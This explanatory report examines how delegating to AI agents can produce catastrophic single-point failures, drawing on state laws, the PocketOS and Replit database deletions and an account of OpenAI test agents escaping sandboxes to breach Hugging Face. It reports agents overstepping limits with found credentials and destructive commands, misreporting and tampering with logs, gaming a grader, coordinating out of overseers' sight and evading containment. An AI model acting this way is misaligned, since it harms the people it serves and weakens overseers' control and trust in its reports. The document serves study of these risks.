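# Delegation to Powerful AI Agents and the Risk of Catastrophic Single-Point Failure

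## What is delegated to an AI agent, and what counts as a catastrophic single-point failure?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through tools, accounts or machines. A person reads a chatbot's text and decides what to do about it, but an agent can run a command, send a payment or change a setting without anyone reviewing the action first. Agents tend to save the most labour where they have the most access and the fewest interruptions, which is also where the risk is largest. If many people depend on a system and one agent can alter or delete it, one mistake by that agent, or by whoever set it up, could harm all of them at once.

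Suppose a company that runs payroll for other employers lets an agent do the routine maintenance on its 400 servers, which means installing security updates, clearing full disks, and restarting crashed programs. An engineer writes the agent's instructions in ordinary English and creates an account for it on the company's systems. The agent is a language model that another program runs in a loop. The program sends the model the instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces a command, the program runs it on a server and sends back the output, and the model produces the next command. This continues until the task is finished, perhaps after several hundred commands.

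The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Its engineer has told the agent to update the test servers at any hour and to ask before changing the live ones, which hold the payroll records. That permission is the agent's authority. An account with exactly those rights would have taken an afternoon to build, so the engineer, who was in a hurry, gave the agent a copy of an existing administrator account, which can erase any server in the company and the backups too. The agent's effective access is what its credentials and connections let it do, whether or not the principal meant to permit it. Here the effective access is far wider than the authority, and only the engineer's instruction limits what the agent does with it.

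The borrowed account is a misconfiguration, meaning a mistake in how an agent or its surroundings are set up. Other examples are a wrong server name in the instructions and an alarm that goes to the mailbox of someone who has left the organization.

Supervision means checking an agent's actions with both the power and the time to stop them. An engineer who can switch the agent off but only reads its log each morning isn't supervising it, because a command that erased a disk at 2 a.m. finished hours earlier. A trainee who watches each command live but isn't allowed to stop any of them isn't supervising the agent either.

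### Capability and authority

Capability is what an agent is able to do if nothing stops it. System administrators have long known that capability alone does not determine how dangerous a program is. Suppose a ten-line clean-up script deletes every file older than thirty days in a named folder. If someone leaves the folder name blank and runs the script from an administrator account, it starts deleting from the top of the disk. All of the harm comes from the script's permissions, since it cannot plan, read or learn.

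In the reverse case, a strong agent has a narrow account and the job of updating one test server. The update fails because the account lacks a right it needs. An old configuration file on the same machine contains a password for the live database. A weak program would stop with an error message, but a strong agent may find the file, recognise the password, log in and finish the job. Nobody authorised that, and nobody at the company had listed the database among the things the agent could touch. The agent need not be hostile to do this, since the password was simply a way to get the update installed.

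The principal cannot write down an agent's effective access on the first day and rely on that list, because effective access depends partly on capability. A more capable agent can do more with the same connections. An agent can bring about only what both its capability and its effective access allow, and some of that may lie outside its authority. Restricting the agent's account is usually a safer repair than rewriting its instructions, because it changes the access, while new instructions change only the authority. Google DeepMind has proposed a framework for delegation that deals with such limits.

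An agent can also cause harm while acting within its authority. An instruction to "clear full disks" gives it permission to delete things. If it frees space by deleting the only copy of last year's tax filings, the fault lies with the instruction, because the agent did what it allowed.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar separation for much larger disasters. On their account a system's effects depend on what it can do, which actions it has permission to take, who uses it and what safeguards surround it, and they reject the shortcut from "more capable" to "more dangerous". They sketch the relation between capability and control as a gap:

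G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The first term on the right stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. The second stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt what AI systems do. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. The paper acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the subtraction is shorthand. It adds that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, and that a steady gap may already be unsafe. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it provides useful vocabulary but no basis for estimating probabilities. Its most relevant point for the payroll company is that fairly limited systems can also be hard to control once people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

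### What "single" can mean

The term "single point of failure" comes from reliability engineering and means a part whose failure stops the whole system because nothing else can take over its work. A single-point failure is the failure of such a part. In January 2016, for example, the Nipigon River Bridge in Ontario partially failed, cutting road traffic between eastern and western Canada for several days because that stretch of the Trans-Canada Highway has no detour.

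The usual remedy is redundancy. If one server is down on 1% of days, and a second fails independently at the same rate, both are down on only one day in 10,000.

That calculation assumes the servers fail independently, which is no longer true if they share a maintenance agent. Suppose the agent has administrator rights over both servers and on one day in 1,000 makes a mistake that takes down both. The chance of losing both on a given day is now about 0.001 + 0.0001, or 0.11%, which is eleven times the earlier figure, although neither machine has become less reliable. A third server would barely help, because it would cut the hardware term to one in a million but leave the agent's at one in 1,000. These rates are invented, but a common administrator is the larger risk whenever it fails more often than all the spares fail together.

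An agent also fails differently from a bridge. The bridge did its damage when it stopped working, but if the maintenance agent stops, the payroll servers keep running for weeks and gradually go out of date. The danger is in what the agent does while it is running. A spare agent gives no protection against this because it cannot restore a disk that the first one erased. The company needs backup copies of everything the agent can destroy, stored where the agent's account has no access.

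The word "single" is also ambiguous. In the simplest case, one agent with one account runs one bad command or series of commands. The payroll company's agent is an example.

The single point of failure can also be a set-up shared by many copies of one agent. Suppose the vendor of the server agent has sold it to 3,000 companies and sends them all revised instructions that contain an error. Within an hour, thousands of copies run the same bad command. These failures all come from one fault, and one party could have caught it beforehand or can withdraw the instructions afterwards.

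Unrelated agents can also fail together. A hospital, a bank and the payroll company might buy their agents from different vendors, with different instructions and accounts, but all three agents might be built on the same language model. If that model mishandles some unusual input, and all three agents receive that input in the same week, they all go wrong. This is a correlated failure, in which many components fail at about the same time from a shared cause. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that failures might stop being isolated when agents share models, infrastructure and decision pipelines, but they give no example of this happening.

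The cases need different fixes. Restricting the agent's account protects the payroll company from its own agent but does nothing for the vendor's other 2,999 customers, who would have gained more if the vendor had first tried the new instructions on ten companies. When unrelated agents share a model, no single customer or vendor sees enough to notice the pattern early. The claim that one badly supervised agent could cause a catastrophe is therefore best limited to one agent, or at most to copies under one set-up, where one correction by one party would have prevented the harm. Including every correlated failure would make the claim easier to defend but would change its meaning.

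### How large is a catastrophe?

If the payroll company lost everything it owned, the result might be no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. The harm would be larger only if it spread to other people. An agent's reach is the set of systems and people that its actions can affect before anyone intervenes. If the company pays 3 million workers, a loss of $1 billion comes to about $333 per worker. Wages that arrive four days late would not usually cost a worker that much, but permanent loss of the records of who is owed what might. These outcomes differ in reversibility, which is how fully, how quickly and at what cost anyone can undo the effects of an action.

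Legislators in two American states have set numerical thresholds for catastrophe. California's came first, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025 and which has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law covers "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or use of such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In either case, the harm must come from "a single incident". Deaths and serious injuries count towards the same total, so 51 serious injuries and no deaths would meet the threshold.

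Size alone does not meet the definition. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
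- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the casualty figure, the billion-dollar figure and the list of conduct. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that this wording replaced the act's earlier term for large-scale harm. No federal statute has displaced either law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state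 AI laws up to late November 2026 were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement.

The thresholds are useful, but the definitions around them leave gaps. Both texts exclude any fall in the value of equity, so a $5 billion drop in a company's share value after an agent's mistake would not by itself count as a catastrophe. Both count intangible as well as tangible property, so deleted data could well qualify. Neither mentions lost business. If an outage grounds an airline for three days, the cancelled tickets may be most of the cost, and it is debatable whether they are "loss of property". Neither text defines a single incident. If 3,000 companies lose their servers in the same hour because of one vendor's bad instruction, a lawyer could probably argue that this was one incident or 3,000.

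The list of conduct is a bigger problem for the payroll example. If the agent misreads an instruction and erases the live servers and the backups, costing the company and its customers $2 billion, the incident involves no weapon, murder, assault, extortion or theft. SB 53 does not define "cyberattack", and an accident on the owner's own machines, by an agent with valid credentials, is a poor fit for the word. It is also hard to say that the agent evaded anyone's control if nobody had ordered it to stop, though the agent that logged in with a stray password comes closer. Accidental deaths raise the same difficulty, since a careless killing is normally manslaughter and the list includes only murder. The California Legislature's findings name both malfunctions and malicious uses as sources of catastrophic risk, but on a plain reading, the definition it enacted covers a malfunction only when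 the result resembles one of the listed acts.

These laws also base their scope on capability, roughly measured by the amount of computing used in training, and apply to developers. They don't cover the ten-line script with administrator rights, whatever it destroys. They probably don't cover the payroll company either, although its engineer made the mistake, because buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically make a business subject to the developer requirements, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes. This scope is defensible for laws that mainly make AI laboratories publish their safety practices and report incidents, but it is a poor test of whether a disaster has happened.

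A sensible definition keeps the statutes' scale of harm but drops their list of conduct. A catastrophe is then a single incident that causes mass casualties or losses of at least about a billion dollars, including lost business. That is a high bar for one company's software, but it is far below the outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki analyse, which are human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human control over the future. They insist that evidence of severe disruption does not establish any of those outcomes.

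A catastrophic single-point failure requires an agent to make an error, the error to spread to people outside the company, and whoever was meant to stop it to fail. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Such a failure differs from fraud. A swindler who uses AI to take $1,000 from each of a million pensioners also causes a billion dollars of loss, but he means to do it and has to succeed a million times. The scenario also assumes an agent good enough for people to hand it systems on which millions depend, yet defective enough to wreck them. A sceptic can fairly doubt that anyone would keep trusting such an agent long enough for this to happen.

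## What damage have single AI agents done inside companies?

The best-documented case resembles the payroll example. PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to keep their reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database, and the backups seemed to be lost too. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, have each published an account. They agree on what the agent did but differ on the backups and on how far PocketOS could have limited the agent's access.

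### PocketOS and Railway

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that a company uses to test changes, when it hit a credential mismatch (roughly, a login that doesn't match what the system expects). It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's machines, although Crane had not asked it to delete anything.

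To do that, the agent needed a Railway credential, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. The credential was an API token, a long string that a program sends in place of a password. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system accepted it for every operation, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request containing the token and the identifier of the volume, which held the live customer data. Railway's system did not require confirmation.

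Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Someone watching the screen could hardly have stopped it once the request was sent, so a person would have had to check the command beforehand. Crane describes no step that required a person's approval.

The backups appeared to be lost too. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume would delete them. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

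Railway recovered the data. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reported within days that the customer was running again with all its data. Information Age notes that Crane also posted about the recovery. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters such as a fire in a data centre, whether or not a customer sets up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the backups looked unavailable on the customer's screen because the agent had used an older route into Railway's system. The loss was therefore reversible from the start, but the rental counters still went a whole weekend without the data.

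The two accounts also differ on whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including one for a single project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He conceded that Railway's set-up screens did not make the choice obvious and the easiest path gave too much access. Both men may be largely right. PocketOS could have confined the token to one environment, but Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that would have allowed only domain changes.

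Railway then gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion requested by a program. Such requests had previously taken effect at once, while customers who deleted a volume through the website already had 48 hours to undo it.

Some of the criticism fell on Crane. Information Age reports that when social media users said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." His answer fairly describes what the agent was authorised to do, but PocketOS had left a working credential where the agent could reach it. The company also had no recent backup of its own outside Railway. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, called the incident an access-control failure. Crane's best defence is that he didn't know what the token could do, and Railway has accepted part of the blame for that.

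The agent's own explanation is the most widely repeated part of the story, but it is weak evidence. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution about details that came from the chatbot itself. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, and it may not match what led to the action. One of the listed rules bans destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Deleting cloud storage is not a git command, although whoever wrote the rule surely would have wanted it to cover this too.

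### Replit, Kiro and a lost television season

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. According to Danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, the agent destroyed his database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code. It had no authority to make changes then, but it did have access to the live data. Explain Analyze's *If Your Guardrail Is a Prompt, You Don't Have a Guardrail* describes what appears to be the same incident, with eleven warnings in capital letters and 1,206 lost executive accounts. Lemkin was working with the agent himself, but it ran commands without waiting for his approval. He wrote at the time that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that it worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on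 recoverable data.

In December 2025 part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), suffered an interruption that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, in an account Amazon disputes. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* quotes the newspaper's sources, who said that engineers let Kiro work on a problem unattended and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that employees told the newspaper Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but those involved here did not need it.

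Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. By its account, the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. It told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

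Amazon's reply explains how Kiro got its access and calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, but it doesn't deny that Kiro ran the deletion, so the two explanations conflict less than they seem to. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, so the case doesn't show that agents make more mistakes than engineers. But Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so it evidently thought that a second reviewer had been missing. Neither side reported any permanent loss of data.

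The evidence is weaker still for the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a reality competition. In October 2026 anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* spread the story in English. Nobody had reported what the agent's job was, so it is unclear what authority it had or who, if anyone, was watching it.

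The broadcaster, TV4, changed its explanation. It first blamed a technical fault, then its programme director said that no AI agent had acted independently and that Mastiff's backup had failed. Later TV4 announced that its investigation had identified "the human factor", not AI, as the cause, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The programme director's wording does not rule out an agent that somebody had told to delete files. The later statement comes much closer to ruling that out, but TV4 has not published its investigation.

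Nobody disputes that the edited work was lost. The raw footage survived, but Mastiff has to edit the whole season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reports that Aftonbladet's sources put the lost work at several hundred days. If an agent was responsible, this is the only one of the four cases where nobody has been able to recover the deleted work.

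### How often does this happen?

Four stories can't show how common such failures are, and the larger collections measure something narrower than their totals suggest. The most careful, *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, dated January 2025 to June 2026, for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect or want. It excluded general complaints, service outages and tasks that were simply too hard for the agent.

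They built their categories by reading 120 posts about failures and then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed. A second model-based step sorted the whole collection. Checked against human readers on 95 posts, it was right about 95% of the time when it assigned a label, but it found only about two-thirds of the labels that the readers had assigned. It flagged 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the total, which contained 6,623 separate failures. The authors divide these into 23 categories in seven groups:

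| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Running on long after progress has stopped |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting an action the agent never took |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Taking a consequential step without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Claiming more certainty than is warranted |
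| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Showing one customer's details to another |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Making a failing test "pass" by skipping it |

The PocketOS deletion would count as an autonomy boundary failure. Most of the other cases are much more mundane, such as an agent that runs in a loop all night and wastes some money and a night's work. The percentages are shares of complaints, and people tend to post about what annoys or alarms them.

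The same researchers checked this with 73 experienced users, who each read short scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether the same thing had happened to them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many participants had experienced it. Of the 17 people asked about agents bypassing security controls, which participants rated among the most serious failures, 5 had experienced it. Participants expected the more serious categories of failure to be harder to notice. These are impressions from a small group, nearly half of them software engineers, but they suggest that public complaints miss some of the most serious failures.

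A much-quoted figure of 188 incidents comes from Cyera, a company that sells data-security products, including one for AI agents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) filtered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 with a language model and reviewed the results by hand. They arrived at 344 verified cases, 188 of them without an outside attacker. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188, and they don't explain the difference. They also define the 188 inconsistently, first as cases without an attacker and elsewhere as cases that involved live corporate systems.

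The incidents are often small, and many are known only from one person's account. Several are single complaints on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. In one, a user wrote that an agent had moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked cryptocurrency between two of his trading wallets without permission, though the money was still his. Another user reported that an agent had deleted much of his Windows drive while he left it alone for about 40 minutes. The report also includes 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot, but it says they were in a publicly accessible database, so the agent may not have done anything wrong.

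Deletion of data or code accounts for 65 of the incidents and financial harm for 19. Three of the financial cases are runaway bills for $47,000 each. It seems at least as likely that one story was counted more than once as that three unrelated companies ran up the same bill. The PocketOS entry lists some data as permanently lost, although Railway had announced the recovery a month earlier.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but press attention also grew over the same period. Nobody has compared the count with the number of agents in use, so it can't show whether each agent has become more or less likely to fail.

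Counts drawn from news are also weak because an article can be counted as an incident whatever it contains. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects press reports of AI incidents and hazards, with summaries written by AI. One entry, OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), is press coverage of a survey by the security vendor SailPoint, in which 80% of companies using agents reported unexpected behaviour. Another, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), is a general account of agents and cyberattacks, but it is still counted as an incident. Neither is a single event that an investigator could examine. Cyera drew on OECD trackers for its own collection.

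A count based on news reports can also be biased in the opposite direction, understating how often agents fail and overstating how bad a typical failure is. Suppose agents at 1,000 companies each delete something important, and 990 of the companies restore it within hours and tell nobody. The press would hear about only the other ten. Surveys avoid some of this bias by asking companies directly. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, but that figure doesn't distinguish a leaked password from a wiped database.

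The gaps in these counts matter less for catastrophes than for everyday failures, because a company can hide a deleted test server but would struggle to hide a billion-dollar loss from its customers, insurers and shareholders. It could more easily hide or dispute an agent's part in the loss, as the arguments over Kiro and the television season suggest. These collections contain no loss of that size, which is decent but not conclusive evidence that deployed agents have not yet caused one.

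### The largest loss so far

Outside AI developers' own tests, PocketOS suffered the largest loss for which both the user and the provider confirm the agent's role. The incident seriously disrupted an unstated number of small businesses for a weekend, and Crane expected the billing records to take weeks to clean up. Nobody has published a cost. If it was $1 million, which is a guess and probably too high, it would be a thousandth of the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe.

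The largest specific bill in Cyera's report is $47,000, about 0.005% of the $1 billion threshold. The loss of the Swedish season may have cost more, though it is still unclear whether an agent deleted the work. If 500 days of editing were lost, at $1,000 a day, the labour would be worth $500,000, or 0.05% of the threshold.

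## What happened when developers' own agents reached outside systems?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets. Unlike PocketOS, which had chosen the agent that deleted its database, Hugging Face had never installed these agents. OpenAI was testing them on its own machines, in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems, and OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

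Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. For the METR report, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their text. They say that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They studied how the agents behaved, not OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the evidence for who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

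### A test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which it must exploit to retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what protections a model needs before release. To measure the most its models could do, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and relied on the sandboxes to contain the agents.

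The sandboxes shared a weak spot. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package service that it hosted internally and that could itself reach the internet. Many of the sandboxes used the same Artifactory credential. The agents were authorized only to install packages, but they were capable enough to find flaws in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, and those flaws gave them access to much of what Artifactory could reach.

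About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

Many of the tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken through the intended weakness, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

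### Two months of warnings

The first signs came during training in May. On 8 May an agent needed online files that it couldn't open to fill in a spreadsheet, so it tried and failed to break into Artifactory, OpenAI's package service, to reach them. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found notes like this and added their own, creating a message board there. By 26 May agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw both the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

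On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security alarm led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, and they found that its agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. Responders investigating the outage found an administrator account that the agents had made for themselves. This time OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew of and built a fresh copy, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again by another route.

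Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI more or less concedes this, writing that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An internal team had seen the message board in May and responders had described it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or did not grasp why it mattered. On 27 June people had the evidence and two weeks to act on it, but they had taken the start of the escape for a nuisance.

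### From one request for help to 700 agents

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of them coordinated the work, and one sent out hundreds of assignments.

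The agents were trying to cheat, and within hours of the first message they had a way to produce the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether an agent had used the intended weakness, so any of them could have submitted its flag and passed. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used that weakness. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and Hugging Face looked like a place to learn how it worked.

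In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as fixated on finding solutions to the test. METR thinks the agents were more strongly motivated by information about the grader. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 gave the grader as a reason and 89 gave solutions or other agents' past attempts, so most gave both. METR used AI agents to read the transcripts and produce these counts, which the investigators had no time to check carefully.

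On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and it shared them on the board. The next day agents used them, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on its live servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began.

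Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. None of them alerted a human, and METR's search found only between three and six agents that considered doing so.

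The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, an agent had made the log show something other than the command it ran. This matters because anyone who supervises an agent by reading its log depends on the log being accurate. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to deceive the grader rather than people, though METR can't rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record.

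### What the agents took, and how the attack ended

The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live site and had full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the staff messaging system. They also copied a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account. Some private data passed through public pages on the site, where others could have seen it. Hugging Face could replace the credentials but can't make the copied data secret again.

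Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That motive is reassuring, but the agents had enough access to delete machines. METR describes one agent that noticed it held a key that could restart or delete running machines, and decided not to use it for either purpose. Hugging Face kept its servers because the agents were looking for information. An agent whose task seemed to call for deleting something, as the PocketOS agent's did, might have deleted them.

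The attack lost most of its force by accident at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board, including all the most important coordinators, stopped running at once. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but doesn't know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

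Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

Meanwhile, agents were still working inside OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alarm reported unusual use of Artifactory credentials, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from the store where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys, and broke out of their container to take over the machine running it. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and learned that the credentials matched the stolen ones. The alarm came 11 days after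 the agents got back onto the internet, and OpenAI discovered what the first note in Artifactory had led to 69 days after that note appeared.

OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked ExploitGym and cut Artifactory out of its research sandboxes. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model, and it locked the model's files away. It also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of alarming activity. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

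An hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took most of a day to spread, but too slow at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitoring, and nobody stopped the run after an alarm on 27 June.

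OpenAI's report gives no figure for the cost. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of model time just to analyse the transcripts, and staff time at both companies must have cost much more. Still, nothing suggests a loss anywhere near a billion dollars, and nobody was hurt.

Both companies have corrected parts of their accounts. OpenAI first called the main model "pre-release", then explained on 28 July that it was a research prototype with no planned release. It added that day that the agents had used four accounts on four other outside services, and that agents in other evaluations had used a few more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes further edits, including softer wording about whether the agents had sought the test answers. It also reports OpenAI's statement that its next model, Astra, was not involved. But according to the technical report, a different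 model from Astra's family regained administrator rights over Artifactory on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

### Did a single point fail?

Hundreds of agents took part, but they ran under one set-up that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI could have prevented the breach by stopping the ExploitGym runs on 27 June and keeping them stopped, or by cutting the sandboxes off from Artifactory before July. So this is a case of copies of an agent running under a shared set-up.

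It fits the engineer's definition less well, because the failure of Artifactory's protections was not enough by itself. The agents also needed the credentials that Hugging Face's users had left in public and flaws in Hugging Face's own software. Without those flaws, the agents would still have reached the internet, but they might have got no further into Hugging Face than its users' accounts. Hugging Face also did not collapse, though it was badly compromised.

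OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", citing the impossible tasks, the agents' persistence and their messages to one another. That description is a little generous, because OpenAI itself created most of these conditions. It ran a benchmark with many unsolvable tasks, gave some agents enough budget to run for days, and used a model it had trained for persistence and teamwork.

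The repair of early July shows that the weakness lay in the shared service itself. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found, but the agents soon found others in the same service. Fixing flaws one at a time could work only if OpenAI found and fixed the remaining ones before the agents found them. Removing the service did not require knowing its flaws.

The number of agents made matters worse. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. An engineer who tests one agent, or ten, will almost certainly see nothing wrong. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

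1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70

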